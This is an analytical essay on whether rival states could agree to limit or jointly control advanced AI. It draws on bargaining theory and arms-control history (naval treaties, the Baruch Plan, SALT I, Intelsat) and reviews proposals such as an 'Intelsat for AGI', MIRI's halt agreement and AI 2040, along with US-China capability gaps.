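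## Agreements on nuclear weapons, navies and satellites between equals and unequals

A party's say in a shared project is likely to depend on what it could get without one. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) modeled a version of this idea for two states that might go to war over territory. In the model, war is least likely when each state already holds about the share it could expect to win by fighting. Political scientists had disagreed about whether peace was more secure when two states were equally strong or when one was far stronger, and studies of past wars had supported both views.

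The states take turns proposing a division of territory, and either can attack instead. Both know who would probably win, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting. Suppose that one state holds half of the territory but would win a war 80 percent of the time. Its rival could rule out an attack by raising that state's share to 80 percent. But the state would probably accept less to avoid the cost of fighting, so the rival offers less and risks war. In Powell's worked example, each side's cost of fighting could be anything from zero to the full value of the territory. If the rival's cost is half that value, its best offer is 55 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance of war.

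The chance of war, averaged over all possible costs, is *d* − *d*², where *d* is the gap between a state's chance of winning and its present share. Once *d* passes one half, the chance stays at 25 percent. In the example, *d* is 0.3 and the chance of war is 21 percent. Two equally strong states that hold 80 and 20 percent of the territory run the same risk. But a state with an 80 percent chance of winning and 80 percent of the territory has nothing to gain from a war. The states in this model agree about their relative strength and may still fight, so disagreement about strength, which Blainey blamed for most wars, is not the only possible cause.

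If this holds for AI powers, equal power makes an equal division stable but does nothing else for peace. A leader and a follower could also have a stable deal, as long as it favoured the leader. But the model covers only two states, and it assumes that their relative strength never changes (Powell studied shifting power in other work) and that a deal makes neither side stronger. It is also a model of war, so it applies only loosely to treaties. If it does apply, we would expect unequal parties to sign unequal agreements, and an agreement to run into trouble when the balance of power no longer matches its terms.

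### Battleships in a fixed ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. Britain had the largest fleet, the United States had the money and shipyards to overtake it, and Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy. In February 1922, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, the five powers also stopped building capital ships for ten years.

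Japan's negotiators wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but got 60. American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and knew they would settle for that. In Powell's model, wars happen because neither side knows the other's lowest acceptable offer, but here the Americans knew Japan's. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, so Japan could still hope to dominate its surrounding waters with a smaller fleet.

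This was mutual restraint, since each country kept sole command of its navy. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the rivals soon competed in cruisers instead. A second treaty filled this gap in 1930. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and it demanded equality in the talks on a replacement. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

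By then, Japan had built nearly all the ships it was allowed, while the United States had built well short of its limits. If power means ships in the western Pacific, Japan had outgrown its share, as one would expect from Powell's result. But if power means the capacity to build ships, the United States was far stronger than the ratio implied, and Japan should have been glad to keep the ratio. Anyone applying the model to history has to choose a measure of power, and can easily choose one that makes the model fit.

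### The bomb under one owner, then two

The most ambitious offer of shared control in the nuclear age came from the United States in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect other atomic work. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

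The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the reverse order, with countries first banning the weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, then working out the controls. He also wanted to keep the veto. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

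The Baruch Plan favoured the United States, the stronger side, as Powell's result predicts, but the Soviet Union still refused it. Power was shifting, because Soviet physicists were already working on a bomb and Stalin could expect equality within a few years. The plan would also have changed the balance by stopping the Soviet programme while American scientists still knew how to build bombs, and by making the proposed authority answer to a United Nations in which the United States had many more friends. A follower that expects to catch up has little reason to accept the leader's terms, and if Chris McGuire is right about China's confidence, China is in a similar position in AI.

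The Baruch Plan shows that a leader may offer to share control even without a rival of equal strength. It is less clear how serious the United States was about the offer, since Baruch insisted on ending the veto, a condition the Soviet Union was almost certain to reject.

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear forces in 1972, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. That May, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for shooting down missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. A country with a good defence might think that it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so both agreed to remain vulnerable. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600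 launchers on land and was allowed up to 950 on submarines, while the United States kept 1,054 on land and was allowed up to 710 on submarines. The United States accepted fewer launchers because it was ahead in bombers and in putting several warheads on one missile, and the agreement limited neither.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing even when they were equally strong. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating over weapons (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM talks. The freeze on launchers also suited the United States, because the Soviet Union was adding launchers each year while the United States was not.

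SALT I was another agreement on mutual restraint. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, though both countries kept observing it for some years. The ABM Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union and ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. Washington cited the danger of missiles from smaller hostile states, but it had also become much stronger than Russia and was still bound by terms it had negotiated with an equal.

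### Shared satellites under an American majority

Governments went furthest towards joint control with Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests it as one possible model for an international AI project, and describes why the United States shared the technology when it could have built the network alone. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and it needed other governments to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private network, which would have served mainly rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they could not build one, and negotiated for the best terms they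 could get.

The interim agreement of August 1964 gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs, which depended on its telephone traffic. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. The treaty, which the British government printed as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0 percent. The treaty's figure must be right, because with it the shares of the 19 founding members add up to exactly 100 percent. Later members could have at most 17 percent between them, which would have reduced the American share from 61.0 to 50.6 percent. A share of 60.1 percent would have fallen to just below half.

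The United States could therefore win an ordinary vote alone, provided enough other members attended. On 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the vote. European members had 30.5 percent, while Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could block a decision by voting together. But for decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly enough votes to meet it, so a united Europe could delay the network by two months but not stop it.

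The United States also kept the most sensitive technology to itself. Contractors had to let all members use the project's inventions royalty-free, but this rule did not apply to rockets, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Armed forces built separate satellite systems.

Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the treaty committed its members to negotiate permanent terms, which they hoped to have in force by 1970. The interim terms applied until permanent ones replaced them, which gave the United States a reason to delay, and the permanent terms took effect only in 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped any one governor's share of the board's votes at 40 percent. It also let a decision pass if all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they had. The United States now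 needed at least three other governors to join it in blocking a decision.

Intelsat fits Powell's prediction of unequal terms between unequal parties, but its members had also planned for their relative strength to change, which his model leaves out. Forethought explains that the United States cared most about the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence in exchange for control of them. A leader that expected its lead to grow would be less willing to make that trade. By the 1990s, Intelsat was competing with regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the Cold War had ended. Its members privatised it in 2001.

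The Soviet Union, Washington's most important rival, never took part and set up its own system in 1971. So the United States shared control with friendly countries, partly to get ahead of the Soviet Union.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Unlike the Washington Treaty and SALT I, which needed no inspectors, the Baruch Plan would have sent them everywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for inspection is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating can't explain the obstacle by itself, because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory.

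In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. A deal between them works only if the watching state is likely enough to catch a violation and what it learns does not give it such an advantage that it would rather break the deal itself.

Suppose that a state can run a secret programme that costs 1 in each period and has a 10 percent chance of producing a new weapon worth 60. Cheating for one period then has an expected gain of 5. The deal can offer the state up to 20 for complying, which it loses if the other side detects the programme or the weapon appears. By Coe and Vaynman's formula (ignoring a small discount for time), the state will comply if the other side has at least a 17 percent chance of detecting an unfinished programme in each period. If spies and satellites already provide a 20 percent chance, the deal doesn't need inspectors. If they provide only 10 percent,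 the deal needs them, and they may see enough to make an attack worthwhile.

An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results still hold when both sides can arm. Two equally strong states that both want a deal may therefore fail to reach one, because each would have to reveal its own weak points to the other.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required, because they might have revealed how weak it was. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The limits on battleships succeeded because spies could check compliance. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to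 hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

This theory is better at explaining what rivals limit than when they limit it. American satellites could count Soviet missiles by 1961, and the United States proposed a freeze in 1964. The Soviet Union, then far behind, refused, and SALT I came only when it had nearly caught up. Parity seems to have helped here by removing the Soviet Union's reason to wait. Vaynman has since offered another explanation for the timing. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of her 2026 book, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

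### What inspectors could check in AI

The parties to an AI agreement might want to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows several methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The table lists some proposed checks and what a rival might learn from each, if Coe and Vaynman's argument applies.

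| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What a rival might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips exist | A register of chip factories | Each country's total computing power and the suppliers it depends on |
| Whether there are hidden data centres | Site visits, suppliers' records, and checks of building designs for secret rooms | The location and layout of sensitive sites, including some unrelated to AI |
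| Whether declared chips stay in place | Cameras that show signs of tampering | How a site arranges and guards its chips |
| What the chips are doing | Secure hardware that records training runs | The kinds of data and training methods behind a model |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors install their own cameras, aimed mainly at the chips. The cameras would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips while revealing less about the rest of the site. The parties might also monitor data entering and leaving a building so that nobody could secretly move a trained model elsewhere.

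Checking what the chips do is harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that would keep records outsiders could verify. The records could show whether a developer used a particular type of data, or how much it trained a model by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). If a data centre recorded nearly everything it ran, inspectors could rule out a large forbidden training run there. They could also check that every publicly available model came from a recorded run, but this check would miss a forbidden model that a country kept secret.

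All of this assumes that dangerous training needs many chips in a few places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites. If training could run on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, checks on AI chips would miss it. Better algorithms cause a similar problem. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, a cheater could reach a banned level of performance after two years with a ninth of the chips, so any limit on chips would have to fall just as fast.

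Like battleships, large AI data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, in their case because they use so much electricity. A rival can watch one being built but cannot tell from outside what it is computing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. The same chips can train a dangerous model and run a bank's customer service, so inspectors would have to look inside the data centre to enforce a rule that separates the two.

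The history of arms control suggests that AI powers would find it easiest to limit the size and number of large data centres, and hardest to limit how they train their models. Nobody learns to build a better battleship by counting a rival's, but they might learn to train a better model from a detailed record of a rival's training run. Anthropic redacted METR's findings because of this problem. Hardware that only reported whether a run had broken a rule would reveal much less. But each side would first have to be sure that the other could not fool the hardware, or use it to spy on its data centres or shut them down.

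### Restraint and joint control

Joint control would require rivals to reveal even more, because every member of a joint project needs to understand what it is building. In these cases, rivals accepted limits on weapons that they could count from a distance, and each kept full command of its remaining weapons. The Soviet Union refused the one plan for joint control that a rival offered it. Intelsat's founders shared control, but they were on friendly terms, and the technology could not have let one of them dominate the others. On this evidence, if the United States and China are nearly equal, they are much more likely to cap their largest data centres than to build superintelligence together.

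Four well-known cases can't prove a rule, and a different four might have looked more hopeful. In 1951, France and West Germany, enemies six years earlier, agreed with four neighbours to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, with American encouragement. Argentina and Brazil, two fairly equal rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. But lists of famous agreements and proposals leave out the rivals who kept arming without negotiating seriously, and Coe and Vaynman's research suggests that they are by far the larger group.

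## Proposed joint AI projects and the balance each one assumes

Several groups have drafted plans for countries to build AI together or jointly stop building it. Most assume the United States is ahead. They differ mainly on whether it should trade away some of that lead now or use it to get better terms later.

### An American majority with limits

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, takes its voting rules from Intelsat, the American-led satellite organisation. The founders would be five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that supply essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, pay for training runs perhaps three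 to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and ban frontier training outside the project.

Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Another 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and companies, and the last 10 percent would go to countries that follow the project's rules. The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what limits to set on the AI's goals and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

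The main limit on the United States is the need for the founders' consent. Companies may own shares but not vote, so if they bought all the shares on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree. But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the founders' consent and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The smaller founders would be foolish to sign that version, since the United States could then reach the threshold alone.

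MacAskill also worries that the United States might seize the project once it had produced AGI. He would therefore put half of the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of all the founders access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed. But the weights have to be decrypted to run the model, and half of the computing would take place in the United States.

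The United States would gain money and researchers from its allies, first claim on the best chips and effective control of a near-monopoly. The allies would gain some say in American AI. They could also apply pressure by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China or start a project of their own. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe AGI will quickly lead to superintelligence. He also thinks they may not need to be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States.

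Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as letting other countries influence a few major decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Those decisions include the ones that would matter most if the project succeeded. The plan needs a leader and a group of allies that can bargain together, but not parity between them. This is why MacAskill would like the allies to form a coalition before they approach Washington.

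MacAskill only tentatively favours his own plan. He is sure that many of the details are wrong, and he fears that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions or let competitors catch up. Forethought does not currently plan to take the work further.

### A coalition without the superpowers

The allies' threat to build their own AI would be more believable if they had already started. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" start building now. These countries have skilled researchers, data and chips, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in November, and its 29 authors come mostly from European institutions.

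Abecassis and colleagues think that if these countries buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier can restrict it, degrade it or copy the data they send, but if they do without, their economies and armed forces may fall far behind. A joint project would give them models that nobody could take away. The blueprint suggests a few main research sites, contributions in money, computing power or staff, and managers who can act quickly. It leaves membership and voting to the founders.

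In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five large sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster of chips will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, roughly what the EU has committed in total. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

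The cost projections may also be too low. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, but its notes cite Anthropic's chief executive as expecting $5–10 billion. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could not match American spending and would probably need much more investment. They hope better methods would make up some of the difference, as they did for DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people now working for American companies, who would have to be willing to leave.

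The partnership's most serious weakness is that it would need American chips to end its dependence on American AI. The US government could stop the project by blocking chip sales, unless the members could retaliate. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce most AI chips, so including the Netherlands would give the partnership much more bargaining power.

In this scheme, the members share control among themselves and not with either superpower. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership would influence international rules even if it never led. It would have to be good enough for its members to refuse an American offer, but it would not have to equal the United States or China. If its members could refuse, the most useful result might be a better version of MacAskill's plan.

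### Equal votes for the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and a team there wants the two leading states to stop working toward it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to be kept in monitored buildings. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit on training useless.

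An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. According to MIRI's *Summary*, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. This goes further than an ordinary mutual pause, because each government could stop a training run in the other's territory. But the two governments would share only the power to forbid, and a jointly monitored development project appears in the proposal just once, as a possible condition for lifting the ban, perhaps decades later.

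The United States and China would have equal votes even though the United States has nearly five times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues justify this by pointing out that either country could ruin the halt. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect the two countries to bring in others with security guarantees, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions.

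The agreement would depend on a belief that whoever wins the race will probably die with everyone else. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments. If American leaders put the chance much lower, they would see their lead as worth keeping and equal votes as a bad deal.

Relative strength matters again when a state cheats. The Executive Council is supposed to settle disputes, but if the United States accused China of a violation, China would have a veto. The other remedy is for a state with credible evidence to act against the offender, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and, in an emergency, launching a cyber or military attack on the facility. This threat would deter cheating only if the attacker could survive the cheater's retaliation. The United States and China therefore each need to be able to hurt the other,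 even if their AI is not equally good.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks, along with the secrets that inspections might reveal and the surveillance powers that governments might abuse. They chose not to have the chips destroyed, so that people could keep using present AI, but a country that openly broke the agreement could then move quickly. Rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. A leader who suspected that a rival was secretly building superintelligence might also tear up the agreement and build it first.

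In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario also known as Plan A, the two countries slow down together instead of stopping. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of chips and move existing ones to data centres that both can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models up to a capability limit, which rises at the same time and by the same amount in both countries. Other states get access to the models and a share of the wealth, but no vote.

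The agreement also has to keep the two economies level. If they started equal and AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A therefore confines growth from AI to special zones that all the parties monitor.

In Plan A, the agreement itself creates parity. China accepts partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It is harder to see why the United States would accept a tie while it is ahead, and Plan A simply assumes that it would. Alexander explains that the scenario has American leaders make only good choices, while other governments act in their own interest. In the story, American officials realise that they cannot slow down safely unless China does too. Real officials could reach the same conclusion, but they could also decide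 to speed up.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the arrangement to last forever. It estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and that anyone cheating with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two countries would have to make superintelligence safe within that time.

A LessWrong post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements before the parties start destroying each other's data centres, and compares this to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The post also doubts that democracies other than the United States would get any real power, because China would not risk being outvoted. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections cannot produce a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.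 Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a stronger international system that exposed their research, constrained their military and weakened the Party.

Friedman's objection is serious because it doesn't depend on mistrust. China could turn down Plan A even if it believed every American promise. A defender of the plan would have to argue that China would not keep its weaker, independent AI for long if the United States went on to build superintelligence.

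### Whether China would join its rival's project

Plan A offers China equality, whereas MacAskill's plan invites China to join but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make joining easier for China. The nine founders would together hold 67 percent of the shares, just above the two-thirds that a major decision requires. Even if China bought every share on sale, the founders could outvote it whenever they agreed.

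If China joined the project, it would receive a share of the profits and could buy the most advanced chips, which would be valuable because American export controls have cut it off from the best ones. If it stayed out but trained no models above 10²⁷ operations without permission, it would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a small share of ownership and a commitment that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. That commitment would be worth much less once the project had superintelligence. If China refused both options, it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

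Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that whoever controls the first AGI might soon be able to disarm every other country, so the project that builds it could become a world government without anyone having decided that it should. Countries outside the project might steal the model, rush to build their own or bomb the data centres to prevent this. Forethought recommends offering them large benefits and credible reassurances, but is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. It does not explain what would make the reassurances credible without that power.

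Forethought also expects a coalition to be harder to restrain than a single country. If the United States built AGI alone, other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the technology. A coalition would have more military strength, might control the entire chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries outside to resist it. The allies would act as a check on the United States from within, but China would be less able to restrain the coalition.

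The project's size adds to the problem. MacAskill wants very large training runs so that the project would be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, even if that means AGI arrives earlier. Beijing would see the spending more easily than the intention to slow down, so a project that began as a way to avoid racing could look like an attempt to win.

China's response would probably depend on whether it thought it could still compete. If it did, it would most likely expand its own programme, as the Soviet Union set up its own satellite system instead of joining Intelsat. If it had lost hope of catching up, it might accept the chips and the money. Some people think the United States should wait until China has lost that hope before offering it anything.

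### Offering a deal after the race is decided

In *The free world must prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that only a secure American lead can produce a stable agreement. He bases this on his belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and that a lead of a few months might be enough.

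Aschenbrenner thinks an AI arms agreement between close rivals would be very fragile, because a country that secretly started a crash programme could win everything. He compares it to a world with no nuclear weapons, where the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. A world where both sides keep thousands is much more stable. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear weapons in the 1980s because each kept so many that a cheat who secretly built some more would have gained little.

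He therefore wants the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead. They could use part of that lead to improve safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology. China would negotiate because it had no better option, and the United States would make the offer to avoid a desperate attack.

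In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) similarly combines an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies with an agreement to limit the spread of advanced chips.

Aschenbrenner is right that a losing side will settle for less, and in the race models, as in his argument, a comfortable lead gives the leader room to be careful. But his deal would give China no say over how the United States built or used superintelligence. By the time of the offer, China would have nothing left to bargain with except a last chance to attack.

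The offer also faces the commitment problem, because China could not punish a broken promise once the United States could overpower it. A very rich America might keep its word anyway, since it would lose little by leaving China alone and sharing some of the wealth. But Chinese leaders would have to stake their country's future on the intentions of American presidents they had never met. They would have a strong reason to act before the American lead became secure, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for dominance before it succeeded.

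The United States may also be unable to gain the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants. He warned that China could match the United States by building power stations faster and stealing its algorithms, and a year later Scher and colleagues estimated the lead at six months. If the United States sought a two-year lead and got only six months, it would be in the close race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous, and it would have shown China that it intended to win.

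Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is weaker than he suggests. He says the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons by offering other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, backed by American military power. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a joint effort by the United States and the Soviet Union, and both kept their weapons. It restricted third countries and did not change the balance between the two main rivals. When the United States was the only nuclear power, the Soviet Union turned down its offer. Aschenbrenner could reply that the Soviet Union refused because it expected to catch up, and that this is why the lead has to be secure.

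A leader could make its promises more believable by giving something up while it still had a choice. Forethought's series describes a modest version, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month when AI reached certain capabilities and invite other countries to draft treaties. If the United States led by six months, the pause would shrink its lead by a sixth but leave it ahead. Forethought is unsure how anyone would enforce the arrangement, and a month is very little time to negotiate.

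### A single development site

Countries would depend less on promises from distant laboratories if everyone's AI were in the same place. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, all the countries with nuclear weapons agree to move frontier AI development to a single complex of data centres. They inspect it closely enough to be sure that nobody is stealing the model or secretly gaining power. Eventually they build a superintelligence that tries to satisfy all of their governments.

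This is the fullest form of joint control between the main rivals. Its membership is also very different from that of MacAskill's project, since only two of his nine founders, the United States and Britain, have nuclear weapons. Each party would need to be able to do the others unacceptable harm until the superintelligence was finished, but they would not need equal AI. The scenario doesn't give a location for the complex, though the host country's army would be best placed to seize it.

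In another scenario, one of the countries tries to build superintelligence in secret, and the others find out and threaten it until it agrees to a multinational project. The post also describes a worse outcome of the same discovery, in which the leader offers small concessions, the others accept because they underestimate the danger, and the leader uses the extra months to pull decisively ahead. The main risk in any offer from a leader, including Aschenbrenner's, is that an honest offer and a delaying tactic would look the same at first.

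The post gives a one in three chance that the leading project will try for a world in which no country dominates. It gives such an attempt a three in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with one in four for an attempt at dominance. These are one person's guesses, not based on a model. The post's historical comparison is more useful. After a defector revealed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, two years passed before foreign governments inspected it. A country close to superintelligence might need to stall its rivals for only a few months.

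## How equal AI developers and states are, and what they have agreed

Whether a few months' delay would change the outcome depends on how far apart the rivals are now, and that gap depends on what is measured. The leading American companies are nearly level with one another. China's best models seem to be some months behind theirs, but China has only about a fifth as much computing power, and its chip industry may be years behind.

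### The best models

Outsiders can test released models on the same problems, so published scores are the easiest evidence to compare. The research institute Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks.

This suggests that no company's released models kept a large lead for long, but it doesn't show how far apart the companies were. Suppose the models two developers have in their laboratories are always equally capable, and each developer releases a model every four months, one starting in January and the other in March. The lead among released models will change every two months. If one developer starts testing each model for three more months before release, it will seem to have fallen behind even though it is still improving its models at the same pace.

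Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into a single index, published these scores for American models in September 2026. The scores for Chinese models on the same index come from a comparison that Xiaomi cited when it released its own model.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
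| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 45 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 44 |

Early that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had been tied at 53, so a single release turned a tie into a five-point gap. That gap was not much smaller than OpenAI's seven-point lead over its nearest Chinese rival on the index, the phone maker Xiaomi. But a lead in points doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. The comparison also leaves out Google's new flagship model, which was announced too late, at the end of September.

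### How far behind China is

The three Chinese models in the table are open, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Since Chinese companies make the strongest open models, these estimates are also a rough guide to how far China is behind.

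They could mislead in either direction. A Chinese company may have a better model than the one it gives away. Chinese companies may also owe part of their position to American work. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (May 2026) reports that the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. If that is true, a short lag could partly reflect how quickly they copy. A developer that mostly copies can stay four months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

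Anthropic warned in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories could cut the gap to a few months, according to Fudan University (2026). The warning implies that Anthropic thought the gap was wider then. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip sales to China, so it has a reason to stress that China is catching up.

Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 so that hackers could not exploit it. Suppose a Chinese company's public model is four months behind an American rival's. If the American company also has an unreleased model four months ahead of its public one, and the Chinese company has released everything, the gap is eight months. If only the Chinese company is holding a model back, the two could be level. Neither government can tell from public scores which is true, so each can believe whichever suits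 it.

### Computing power, chips and research

In May 2025, the United States had five times China's share of the world's AI computing power, by Segal's figures. A fivefold advantage seems hard to square with a lag of a few months, but the two may be consistent. The growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse report, 4.5-fold a year for the compute in notable training runs and threefold for algorithms, multiply to 13.5. At that pace, a developer with equally good algorithms and a fifth of the leader's compute would need about seven months to reach the leader's present level. If the supply of compute stopped growing and only algorithms improved, it would need about 18 months. (The comparison is rough, because a country's total computing power doesn't determine the size of its largest training run.)

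The same fivefold advantage also matters after training. If both countries had models that did equally well on every test, the United States could still run about five times as many copies, so its AI could do much more work.

China's position looks weakest in chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence is the H200. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended American export controls and said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build up their own chip industry, The Straits Times reported. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind". The low orders could also mean that Beijing is willing to accept worse chips for a while to stop depending on the United States. The chip rules that the US Commerce Department tightened just before the Shenzhen summit also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing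 power.

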